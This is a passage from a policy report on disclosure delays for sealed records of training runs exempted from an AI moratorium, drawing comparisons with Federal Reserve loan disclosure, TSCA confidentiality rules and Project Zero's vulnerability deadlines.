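The number of bodies that can object also affects whether a file is released on time. Suppose the developer, the Coalition Technical Body, the United States and China all had to clear the medical run's file, and each did so on time in nine cases out of ten. If their delays were independent, the whole file would be on time only about two-thirds of the time. With ten bodies, it would be on time about a third of the time. A sensible rule would let each body object only to passages that contain its own information, much as the oversight office restricts referrals, and would release the rest of the file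 on the due date. The State Department has begun to do something similar by publishing individual chapters as agencies clear them, so that one disputed document no longer holds up a whole volume.

An even simpler way to avoid a late review is to write the public version when the authority grants the exemption. The developer would submit a short public account of the non-technical facts about the run along with the sealed record, and the authority could compare the two before giving permission. Nothing would be left to redact by the due date. But the account has to be written for the public from the start. The declassification board chose the 7,000-word briefing summary partly to avoid the work of reviewing all the underlying briefings, but the summary was still secret in September 2026.

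Someone would have to check the date on the public version as well as its contents. When the Information Security Oversight Office inspected 161 classified documents in 2024, it found errors in 34% of them. The most common error was a missing source list, but some documents had the wrong period of secrecy. An authority that licensed a few dozen runs a year could check every file by hand, which is impossible for a government that classifies millions of documents.

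The 25-year period is no guide for AI, though it may suit records that mostly historians will read and whose secrets include the names of living people. The file on the medical run would come out in month 300, more than 24 years after the model's release, when most of the officials who granted the exemption would have retired. Its technical secrets would be worthless long before then if efficiency kept improving at anything like the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, after 25 years a single H100 chip could match the run in a few thousandths of a second. The trend surely won't last that long, but even a period one-tenth as long could be too long.

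## How do central banks, chemical regulators and software security teams delay disclosure?

Some institutions publish sensitive records after much less than 25 years. The US central bank waits about two years to name the banks that borrowed from it, and a Google security team publishes details of software flaws after 90 days. American chemical companies can keep information confidential for ten years, and since June 2026 they have had to ask for more time or lose the protection. These secrets mostly concern a particular company, as the file on an exempted run would, so they are a closer comparison than diplomatic cables.

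### Naming the banks that took emergency loans

An emergency loan from a central bank resembles an exemption because officials grant it to a particular company, which may gain a great deal from it. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) lends to banks through its discount window, a permanent facility for short-term loans against collateral. In a severe crisis, the Fed can also open temporary facilities under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, and some of these lend to companies that aren't banks.

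The Fed used to keep secret the names of banks that borrowed from its discount window. It argued that if the names were public, depositors would take a loan as a sign of trouble, and banks would avoid borrowing when they most needed to. In November 2008 the news company Bloomberg sued for the names under the Freedom of Information Act. It won in two federal courts, and in March 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear a final appeal. On 31 March, Institutional Investor's *Fed Reveals Discount Window Loans Details* (2011) reported that the Fed had named the foreign banks and regional US banks that used the discount window during the 2008 crisis. The Fed had published its total lending all along, but the totals didn't show which banks it had helped or how many were foreign.

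By then Congress had set a timetable for disclosing future loans. Section 1103 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, requires the Fed to publish each borrower's name, the amount of the loan, the interest rate and the collateral. The Federal Reserve (2020) gives the delay for discount-window loans as approximately two years. Publication is due on the last day of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter of the loan. Loans made on 1 January and 31 March 2024 were therefore both due for publication on 31 March 2026, after 27 and 24 months respectively. The Fed's chair can publish earlier if this would serve the public interest without harming the lending programme, but the section gives nobody the power to publish later.

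This timetable is only slightly faster than the lawsuit was. Had it applied in 2008, the loans made that October, at the height of the crisis, would have become public on 31 December 2010, three months before their actual release. The main gain is that the date is now certain and no journalist has to spend years in court to get the borrowers' names.

For emergency facilities, the delay instead starts when the Fed ends the authorization for the whole facility, and the Fed must publish the borrowers' details one year later. If a facility stays open for nine months, the Fed publishes the name of a company that borrowed on the first day 21 months after the loan, and the name of one that borrowed on the last day after 12 months. Because the Fed is not obliged to name any borrower while the facility is still lending, companies that need help should be less reluctant to apply.

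The Fed controls this starting event, so an official who wanted to protect a borrower could leave an unused facility formally open. Congress therefore treats a facility as closed 24 months after its last loan, which means borrowers' names must come out within three years of that loan. A similar rule would work badly for exempted runs, because the exemption for medical technology might stay open for as long as the moratorium lasts. If the delay began when that category closed, every medical run could stay secret until then. It would be better to start the delay when each run is granted its exemption.

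### How much early naming hurt

The best evidence that naming borrowers does harm comes from the Great Depression. In February 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, began to make confidential loans to banks, alongside a nearly identical facility at the Fed. On 22 August, the Clerk of the House of Representatives published partial lists of the corporation's borrowers on his own initiative. The banks had not expected this, so they couldn't have avoided the loans for fear of exposure. Because the lists were incomplete, researchers can compare the named banks with others he left out.

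Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, made this comparison and found that depositors withdrew more money from the named banks. A 2017 version with the same title also found that the effect faded for banks on earlier lists once later lists named others. The published abstract no longer mentions that result, so the finding probably deserves less weight. Anbil concludes that a lending facility would suffer less from stigma if it never revealed its borrowers.

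*Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) describes how accepting help from a rescue programme stigmatizes a bank, which in turn damages the programme's reputation. Banks might then avoid the programme even if they need the money.

This is a good argument for some delay, but a weaker one for permanent secrecy. When the first list appeared, none of the loans was seven months old and the banking crisis was still going on. Depositors in 1932 had reason to ask whether a named bank would survive the month. If the names had been published two years later, depositors would mostly have learned about a danger that had passed. Secrecy also doesn't entirely remove stigma. As Anbil and Vossmeyer point out, the discount window arguably had a bad reputation before the 2008 crisis began, even though the Fed was keeping borrowers' names secret at the time. Anbil's conclusion also concerns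 only how to reduce stigma, and officials could easily do favours through a facility that never named its borrowers.

The argument is weaker still for AI developers. Depositors can ruin a bank in days by withdrawing their money, but a company would face no similar danger if people learned it had permission to train a medical model. The news might even raise its share price. Publicity could attract thieves or protesters, and rivals would learn something about the company's plans. These are reasons to withhold the site's location and the technical details, but they seem too weak to justify hiding the developer's name for two years.

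The Fed's list of what to publish is more useful than its delay. The list covers the borrower, amount and terms of each loan, which is what an outsider needs to spot favouritism, and leaves out everything else the Fed knows about the bank. On the discount-window timetable, the equivalent facts about the medical run would appear between month 24 and month 27, at least 17 months after the model's release.

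### Chemical secrets that lapse after ten years

Unlike the rules for patents and classified records, American chemical law requires a company to justify its secrets again or lose them. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), companies send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about the chemicals they make or import, and they can claim parts of it as confidential business information. Congress amended the Act in June 2016 so that most new claims last ten years. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), claims in the notices that companies file to get an exemption from the normal rules for new chemicals will typically expire ten years after filing.

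The first claims were due to expire on 22 June 2026. According to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*, EPA had to warn each company by 23 April, 60 days ahead. The company then had until 23 May, 30 days before the expiry, to ask for an extension and explain why it still needed one. EPA was supposed to decide by 22 June and could grant up to ten more years. If EPA refuses, it must give the company its reasons at least 30 days before it releases the information.

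A company that does nothing loses its protection without further warning. This is a sensible default, since many ten-year-old secrets no longer matter to anyone, and EPA doesn't have to review the files to find that out. EPA may then publish the information, but the rules set no date by which it must. An expired secret could therefore stay in a government database for a long time, much as declassified records wait years for an archivist.

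EPA's own delays can also prolong secrecy. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a presentation for companies, explains that if the agency doesn't give notice or review a request on time, the information stays confidential until it does. In a January 2026 notice, EPA also told companies to hold back their requests if its new online form was late, and promised not to release anything in the meantime. A company that has followed every rule shouldn't lose a valuable secret because an official was slow, and EPA can't make information secret again once it has published it. But this approach also lets the agency keep information secret simply by falling behind.

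EPA could easily fall behind, because it must review every extension request, whereas it has to check only a 25% sample of many initial claims. The law firm Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that the agency expects the expiries to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. At the end of May 2026, EPA was still removing submissions from its lists that were not subject to expiry, and its public inventory still lacked expiry dates for some confidential chemicals. It is too early to judge how well the system works. The important figures will be the number of companies that let their claims lapse, the share of extension requests that EPA refuses and the amount of information it publishes.

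The test for an extension may not be very demanding. For most information other than a chemical's identity, a company can ask EPA to rely on the justification in its original filing, so it could get a second decade of secrecy with the same argument. An authority over exempted runs should at least ask what has changed since the grant. For example, if the developer of the medical run argued that its plans were secret because the product wasn't on sale yet, that argument stopped applying in month 7.

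TSCA is better at stopping companies from restarting the delay. A company that amends its filing doesn't get a new ten years. For a chemical's identity, the ten years run from the first approved claim that any company made after the 2016 amendments, so a company that files in the eighth year gets only two years of protection. Exempted runs would need a similar rule. Otherwise a developer could keep delaying the release of the whole file by requesting a small change to its exemption every few months.

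Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), companies don't have to renew confidentiality claims for manufacturing processes, the full composition of mixtures, specific production volumes, or the names of suppliers and customers. A chemical's identity has the same protection only until the chemical is first offered for sale, after which the claim can lapse. Congress thus protected manufacturing details more strongly than chemical identity. The same division would suit exempted runs, with training code treated like a manufacturing process. TSCA also gives lasting protection to information about "use, function, or application", but copying that exception would be a mistake because it would hide the purpose of the run.

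On the TSCA timetable, the medical run's file would lose its confidentiality in month 120 unless the developer had asked for an extension.

### Announcing a software flaw before explaining it

Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, works with much shorter periods. Attackers can use a published description of a flaw, but if the flaw is kept secret, they may find it themselves while the software's maker (the vendor) is slow to fix it.

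For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes the technical details after 90 days if there is still no fix. Figures in Project Zero (2019), an FAQ updated in July 2025, suggest that vendors take the deadline seriously. Of 1,927 flaws since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix.

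These figures have no comparison group, and vendors might have become faster anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors handled its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so some of the faster fixes may have delayed fixes for other flaws. Still, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and it helped that the team granted extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest delay was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in computer processors.

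In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier step, which Willis (2025) announced as a trial. About a week after reporting a flaw to the vendor, the team now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline. It withholds the technical details and any code that would help someone find or exploit the flaw.

The notice is mainly for companies that build the vendor's software into their own products. A phone maker, for example, may depend on a chip company's driver without knowing that the chip company is working on a fix. With the notice, the phone maker can ask about the fix and prepare an update. The public can also see whether the vendor meets its deadline. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 flaws that were still within their deadlines and six that had passed them without a fix.

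### Objections to the early notice

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the pressure the change added on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is could cause unnecessary panic. He also objected that Google is not neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The November 2026 list gives some support to both sides of that argument. Apple's products accounted for 33 of the 44 flaws within their deadlines, but five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which a team favoring Google would presumably have left out.

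A more technical objection is that even a bare notice can help attackers. Willis replied that the team releases nothing that would materially help anyone find a flaw. That is convincing for a product as large as Windows, but less so for small open-source projects, where anyone can read each change as the developers make it. In the thread *Policy and Disclosure* (2025) on the forum Hacker News, a programmer gave the example of libpng, a software library for reading images. Its main version had 41 changes in three months, at least 25 of which did not affect the code. An attacker who knew that a fix was coming would have had at most 16 changes to inspect.

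Another commenter recalled that in March 2025 a blogger posted a vague warning about a monitoring program called atop. Strangers speculated about the problem and harassed the program's developers until the blogger gave more details the next day. Project Zero's notices come up to three months before the details. The people under pressure are often volunteers. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* describes the frustration of FFmpeg's maintainers as automated bug reports add to their unpaid work on a video program that large companies depend on.

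On the other side, a user of the software argued in the Hacker News thread that a notice lets customers protect themselves. They can put the affected product behind a firewall or ask the vendor when a fix will arrive. These benefits are modest, but customers who first learn of a flaw on day 90 can do neither before then.

### Shorter deadlines because of AI

Project Zero changed its deadlines again in November 2026. Until then, if a vendor fixed a flaw in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

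The reason is that AI has made software flaws harder to keep secret. Attackers can now work out a flaw almost immediately by studying the fix, and they are more likely to discover it independently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason for cutting its 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports from January 2027. Anthropic also admitted that it had not yet published some serious flaws that were past its existing deadline, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

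Project Zero chose to shorten its disclosure period in stages after consulting vendors, who warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also thought it might lead companies to neglect more serious flaws from other sources or give up on the deadline altogether. A staged timetable would also be useful in a moratorium. Google and Anthropic can change their policies at any time, but a treaty is much harder to amend, as the history of the eighteen-month patent rule suggests. The parties could therefore write the later, shorter periods into the treaty at the start, although they would have to guess how fast AI secrets will lose their value.

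Project Zero also stopped basing the publication date on whether a flaw had been fixed, because negotiating that question with vendors took a lot of work. It will still report whether vendors have fixed their flaws. The team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and it wanted a rule that a computer could apply. An authority over exempted runs would handle fewer cases, but it would have the same reason not to start the delay at an event people can argue about, such as the moment when a model is "finished".

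### A two-step notice for exempted runs

The two-step design could work well for exempted runs. For the medical run, the authority would publish a notice in month 0 with the developer's name, the stated purpose, the planned FLOP and the date when the rest of the file is due. The notice could also give the reasons for the grant if they revealed nothing technical. Schneier's complaint about severity is a good argument for including the purpose and the FLOP, because without them readers couldn't tell a small diagnostic model from one near the frontier.

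The libpng problem would partly apply here. If an authority granted only a few dozen exemptions a year, spies and rivals would read each notice and know which developer to watch. But they would not learn how to train the model, and rivals may well hear about a large project anyway. For some safety tests, such as tests of whether a model can help design weapons, a government could argue that even the purpose is sensitive. The authority could then publish a vaguer purpose, but it should still have to publish the name, the date and the size of the run.

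A software vendor uses its 90 days to fix a flaw, and the coming publication gives it a reason to hurry. The developer of an exempted run has nothing to fix, so the delay only gives its secrets time to lose value. People checking an exemption also mostly don't need the technical details that defenders need about a flaw, so the second step for an exempted run could leave out more than Project Zero does.

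The table compares the rules, with separate rows for the Fed's two timetables and for Project Zero's notice and details.

| Rule | Starting event | Delay | Possible extension | Who mainly benefits from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, discount window | The quarter of the loan | About two years | None | The borrowing bank |
| Fed, emergency facilities | The end of the facility's authorization | One year | None, but the Fed has some control over the starting event | Borrowers and companies that may still apply |
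| TSCA, most claims | Submission of the information | Ten years | Up to ten more years if EPA approves | The company that submitted the information |
| Project Zero, notice | Report to the vendor | About a week | None announced | The vendor |
| Project Zero, details | Report to the vendor | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Rare exceptions | The vendor and its users |

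## How quickly do the secrets of a training run lose their value?

Some kinds of information in the file on an exempted run would be stale by the time the model went on sale, while others would stay dangerous for years. The table gives rough estimates for the medical run.

| Information | Who could exploit it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, purpose and size of the run | Rivals planning a competing product | Until release in month 7 at the latest |
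| Evaluation results | Rivals, and people looking for dangerous uses | Mostly until release, but longer if a test exposed a danger that nobody has fixed |
| Algorithmic insights | Rivals and covert projects | Months for rivals, possibly years for covert projects |
| Training data | Rivals, and anyone who wants patients' records | Often years for commercial data, and a lifetime for medical records |
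| Site details | Thieves, spies and saboteurs | As long as the developer uses the site |
| Model weights (the learned parameters) | Anyone with enough chips to run the model | Until an equally capable model is freely available |

Just knowing that a run has succeeded can help rivals. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs put effort into repeating a breakthrough because they now know it is possible. A notice in month 0 would have little of this effect, since nobody knows yet whether the medical model will work. Evaluation results would have more, but after month 7 anyone with access to the model can run their own tests, so keeping the ordinary results secret would protect little.

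Data probably keeps its commercial value for longer. Even developers who let anyone download their models keep some things secret, such as the mix of data they trained on, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

Algorithmic insights are the hardest case, because rivals and covert projects could both use them, and probably for very different lengths of time.

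### How soon rivals catch up

Despite limited public information, a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread at a similar pace. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and Epoch AI reports that several other labs followed within months, sometimes with much less computation. It estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that o1 used 4 × 10²⁵.

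A rival that knows exactly what to do still has to train its own model, which Epoch AI assumes would take about three months. Even if the release of the medical model in month 7 revealed all its methods, a rival could finish a copy in month 10 at the earliest. A rival working at the AlphaFold team's pace would finish around month 14. These are all examples of successful copying, so they leave out any technique that nobody managed to copy.

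These estimates are also measured from the release, when the developer may already have had a long head start. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months and finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They still guess that a well-connected outside researcher would gain only as much from joining a leading AI company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. This informal estimate covers only information that helps make AI safe, but they think algorithms have been the least important part of what insiders know.

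Buck and Anders expect competition to shrink this advantage in the near term by pressing every company to release its good models quickly. A company that was far ahead could wait longer. An exempted developer might well be in that position, since the law would be holding its competitors back.

There is more data on how long competitors take to match a model's abilities. Much of it concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on tests of hacking ability in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten for earlier models.

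Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Three months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had beaten the leading American models in a coding comparison. According to the newest figures, in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi K3's successor took 93 days to match an American closed model, and Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

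*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

Most of these estimates fall between three and ten months, but they measure how long an advantage lasts, and an advantage can end before the secret behind it gets out. A competitor can match a model by using its own ideas or by training on the model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computation needed severalfold. The original method could stay secret throughout, and a covert project might still want it.

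The lags also come from a period when any company with enough chips could train any model it liked. Under a moratorium, a rival would need its own exemption to copy the medical run at full size. The medical run's developer might therefore keep its commercial lead for much longer than ten months, even if the recipe were public. This weakens the commercial case for a long delay, although rivals could still use some of the techniques in smaller, permitted runs.

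### How much of a model's quality comes from private technique

Publishing a recipe does little harm if most of a model's quality comes from the number of chips its developer owns. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of recipe and computation. They related the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to the computation used in training, the release period and the developer. The release period accounts for techniques that spread through the whole industry. Any consistent advantage that remains with one developer is its "secret sauce".

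These company-specific advantages explained 14 to 18% of the differences in performance. For the best models, computation accounted for 80 to 90% of the result. The computation used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in technique contributed a factor of 7.5, or a little over threefold a year. A company that stole a competitor's methods but had only a tenth as many chips would probably still be behind.

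Technique matters far more in smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Among the major developers, the computation needed for a fairly low score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the larger run would need written approval from inspectors, while the smaller one would need no permission. A covert project would presumably be short of chips, so it would be training smaller models, where private technique makes the most difference.

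The 61-fold figure probably overstates the value of a published file. The company effect includes good datasets, skilled engineers and larger "teacher" models, which a reader could not copy from a description. It also makes Microsoft 60.5 times as efficient as small developers, but DeepSeek, whose efficiency alarmed investors, only 2.3 times as efficient. This suggests that the effect reflects much more than clever algorithms. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. If a company that knows all its own secrets gets such uneven results, an outsider with one file might struggle to reproduce its best work.

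### Why insights leak, and why governments care

Insights can also get out without being published. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), explains that model weights can sit on a few guarded servers, whereas insights are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. Participants in a workshop with 20 experts said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

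The RAND report says some insights are an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years, because they differ in how easily competitors can discover or steal them. Some ideas become obvious as soon as the product is on sale, as happened with reasoning models, while a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model. A training system is also harder to steal if it is complicated and has tens of thousands of lines of code.

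The national security concern is that a country that obtained another's best methods could partly offset a shortage of chips, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one working model. Methods for improving a model after its main training are a particular worry, because small groups could cheaply apply them to models that are already public.

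The report acknowledges that a training recipe is of little use to someone without chips, data and engineers, although that person could sell it to someone who has them. It also takes no position on which insights should be secret, since some would do more good if they spread. For example, sharing a technique that improves medical reasoning is different from sharing one that makes weapons easier to build.

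If insights leak anyway, a delay protects less than it appears to. The forecasters who wrote the AI 2040 scenario, about a US-China agreement to slow AI down, made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under three sets of rules:

| Rules | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Developers publish nearly all research at once | About 67% |
| Researchers work inside a guarded site but can come and go, and auditors' reports leave in redacted form | About 47% |
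| Researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot send information out | About 14% |

The forecasters say they are not security experts, and they give no period over which the leaks would happen, so the differences between their estimates matter more than the exact numbers. They guess that about 70% of what would leak under full publication would also leak from a guarded site, and that only confining the staff would greatly reduce leaks. Few medical researchers would accept confinement. The forecasters favour immediate publication of nearly everything, mainly because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects.

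Under the draft treaty, the governments of the United States and China would both see the whole file, so a covert project run by either could learn the medical run's methods in month 0, however long publication was delayed. Secrecy would still help against other states and private groups. They probably have fewer chips and weaker researchers, so they would have more trouble using the methods, but they would also have more to gain from them.

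### What a halt does to the shelf life

A secret loses its value when someone else discovers it or when the field finds something better. A moratorium is meant to slow the research that leads to both, so the more successful it is, the longer old secrets will stay useful.

Suppose the medical run's file contained an insight that halved the computation needed to train a model. If methods elsewhere kept improving threefold a year, they would match this gain in about eight months. The table shows how long it would take if progress were slower, or if the insight cut the computation to a tenth.

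| Speed of algorithmic progress | Time to match a halving | Time to match a cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as in recent estimates | 8 months | 25 months |
| Half that speed | 15 months | 50 months |
| A quarter of that speed | 30 months | 101 months |
| No progress | Never | Never |

The same thing would happen to the gaps between models. Open-weight models were eight points behind on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points equals about seven months of progress at the average pace. The measured lag is shorter, at four months, probably because the best models improved unusually fast that winter. Non-reasoning models improved by only six points a year, and at that pace an eight-point gap would take 16 months to close.

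For a covert project, even these periods may be too short. A company's secret is worth little once every competitor has something as good, but a covert project only needs methods good enough to build a dangerous model with the chips it has. A two-year-old recipe may be the best it can get, especially if newer recipes are still under seal. Many insights also remain useful when combined with newer methods. Even if other methods have become twice as efficient in the meantime, an insight that nobody else has found may still halve the remaining computation.

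A cap would also make each insight more important. According to the RAND report, the computation used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, alongside the threefold gain from algorithms. A moratorium would stop the growth in computation, so developers would have to rely on better methods and data to improve their models.

### Would algorithms keep improving under a cap?

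Finke expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit alone, because developers would go on finding better algorithms and training data. The MIT study by Mertens and his co-authors gives this some support, since it found that private techniques made the most difference in small models, and a cap still allows small experiments. Developers could also use their existing models to look for better algorithms, since a cap on training doesn't limit research assistance. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from such assistance were noticeable at most, but expected them to grow within a few years.

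Other evidence suggests that progress would be slower than threefold a year. AI labs use most of the computation they buy for experiments, and researchers often need large experiments to test whether a technique still works at scale. Some innovations, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), save more computation as training runs get bigger. Some past algorithmic progress may therefore have depended on the growth in computing power that a moratorium would end. Small models have also improved by learning from larger ones, and a cap would prevent labs from training larger, better models for them to learn from. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if computation stops growing at its past rate.

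Besides a cap, the draft by Scher and colleagues includes the whitelist and the ban on publishing prohibited research. Without an exemption, a researcher could lawfully try a new training technique only in a run smaller than 10²² FLOP.

Nobody has observed algorithmic research under either kind of rule. A plausible guess is that progress would continue at half its old speed or better under a simple cap, and at a quarter or less under the full draft. At that slower pace, a tenfold insight from the medical run could still be useful eight years later. The whitelist makes such an insight unlikely in an ordinary exempted run, but an exemption for safety testing might well allow unusual methods.

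The commercial evidence can't establish a safe publication date for algorithmic insights, because competitors may catch up with a product in three to ten months while the method behind it could still help a covert project. Waiting eight years in every case would also be a poor policy, because most insights will turn out to be minor or will appear elsewhere much sooner.

### Waiting for a condition instead of a date

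Some information becomes safe to publish once people have acted on it, however long that takes. Anthropic (2026) announced on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. A software patch can't remove these weaknesses, because the mathematics behind the methods is itself at fault. Users have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that relies on different mathematics.

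Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They informed the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

A fixed delay would fit this case badly. Under the eighteen-month rule for patents, the details would come out in June 2028. If many banks and hospitals were still using the old cryptography, publication would help attackers break into their systems. If everyone had switched by the end of 2027, the last six months of secrecy would protect hardly anyone. It would make more sense to publish once the important systems have switched, with a definition of "important" that outsiders can check.

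While the details stay secret, people who rely on a particular system can't tell how worried to be. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, and the companies have not named the affected algorithms. People do know that the weaknesses exist and that switching is the remedy, which is what they most need to act.

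The choice of condition matters as much as the decision to have one. Publishing the details of a software flaw as soon as a programmer has written the fix can be too early. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The right condition would have been that most users had installed the fix. For weaknesses in cryptography, even a complete switch to a new system might not be enough if the weaknesses affect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and stored.

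Conditions are also easier to dispute than dates, as Project Zero found with its vendors, and easier to abuse. An authority that wanted to hide an embarrassing exemption could choose a condition so vague that nobody could show it had been met. It would be safer to use conditions only for specific passages and to publish each condition with a plain description of the passage's subject.

The clearest case for tying an exempted run's disclosure to an event would be a test that revealed a danger. If the medical model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital software, the authority could withhold the details until hospitals had installed the fixes. It could release an algorithmic insight once someone else had published the same technique, because secrecy would no longer achieve much.

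An insight that nobody else has published would require a change to the moratorium before disclosure. Suppose the insight halves the computation needed for training. A covert project could then match the medical run in three months with about 190 H100 chips instead of 380. Before publishing the insight, the authority could halve its FLOP limits and make sure its inspectors could find clusters of 190 chips. If they couldn't, the technique would have to stay sealed, possibly for as long as the moratorium lasted. The authority could still publish the developer's name, the purpose of the run and the reasons for the exemption much earlier.

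## How late can outside scrutiny come and still matter?

Suppose the developer of the medical run lied in its application and is really training a general-purpose model. If outsiders find out early enough, they can press the authority to stop the training, or at least to restrict what the developer does with the finished model. If they find out later, they can still demand a penalty for the lie and better rules for future applicants. The prospect of exposure can also discourage a developer from lying, even if exposure would come a year or two after the run.

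### What is still possible in month 2, 6, 12 or 18

An order to stop the run is only useful until training ends in month 4. Restrictions on the model work best before month 5, when the developer's staff start using it. They become much weaker after month 7 if the developer lets anyone download the model, because nobody can recall the copies. If the developer only sells access, the authority can order it to switch the service off at any time. A penalty can come years later if the evidence survives and the law still allows it. Improving the rules helps at any time, but every exemption the authority grants under the old ones gives another developer a chance to try the same trick. The table assumes 30 exemptions a year.

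| Public learns in | Stopping the run | Restricting the model | Punishing the lie | Exemptions under the old rules so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | Possible, with two months of training left | Possible before anyone uses it | Possible | 5 |
| Month 6 | Too late | Possible after one month of internal use, before public release | Possible | 15 |
| Month 12 | Too late | Possible after seven months of internal use and five on the market, unless people have downloaded it | Possible | 30 |
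| Month 18 | Too late | Possible after 13 months of internal use and 11 on the market, unless people have downloaded it | Possible, but with older evidence | 45 |

Month 2 looks better in the table than it would be in practice. The objectors would have to persuade an authority that had approved the run only two months before. The draft treaty allows a run to be paused only if monitoring finds worrying capabilities, and a half-trained model might not show any yet. A developer with enough chips could also finish the run within days, so month 2 would be almost a month too late. The only time to stop a run that fast is between the grant and the start of training.

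What the public learns also matters. A notice in month 0 with the run's purpose and size might lead specialists to ask why a diagnostic model needs so much computation, but they couldn't tell from it that most of the training data was computer code. The public release in month 7 might expose the lie under any disclosure rule, since anyone could ask the "diagnostic" model to write a program. A careful cheat would therefore release a restricted version and keep the general one for its own staff, so that outsiders couldn't test it.

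### The months after training ends

Internal use is worrying mainly because AI companies use their new models to help build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, who opposes a general pause, proposes legislation to limit the speed of this process. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

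If the wait starts when training ends, it would last until month 6 or 7 for the medical run. People who learned of the lie in month 6 could object before the model had legally done any AI research, whereas without a wait they would be a month late. But the developer could avoid the wait with the same lie that got it the exemption, because the proposal covers frontier models with significantly greater capabilities and the developer says it is training a diagnostic tool.

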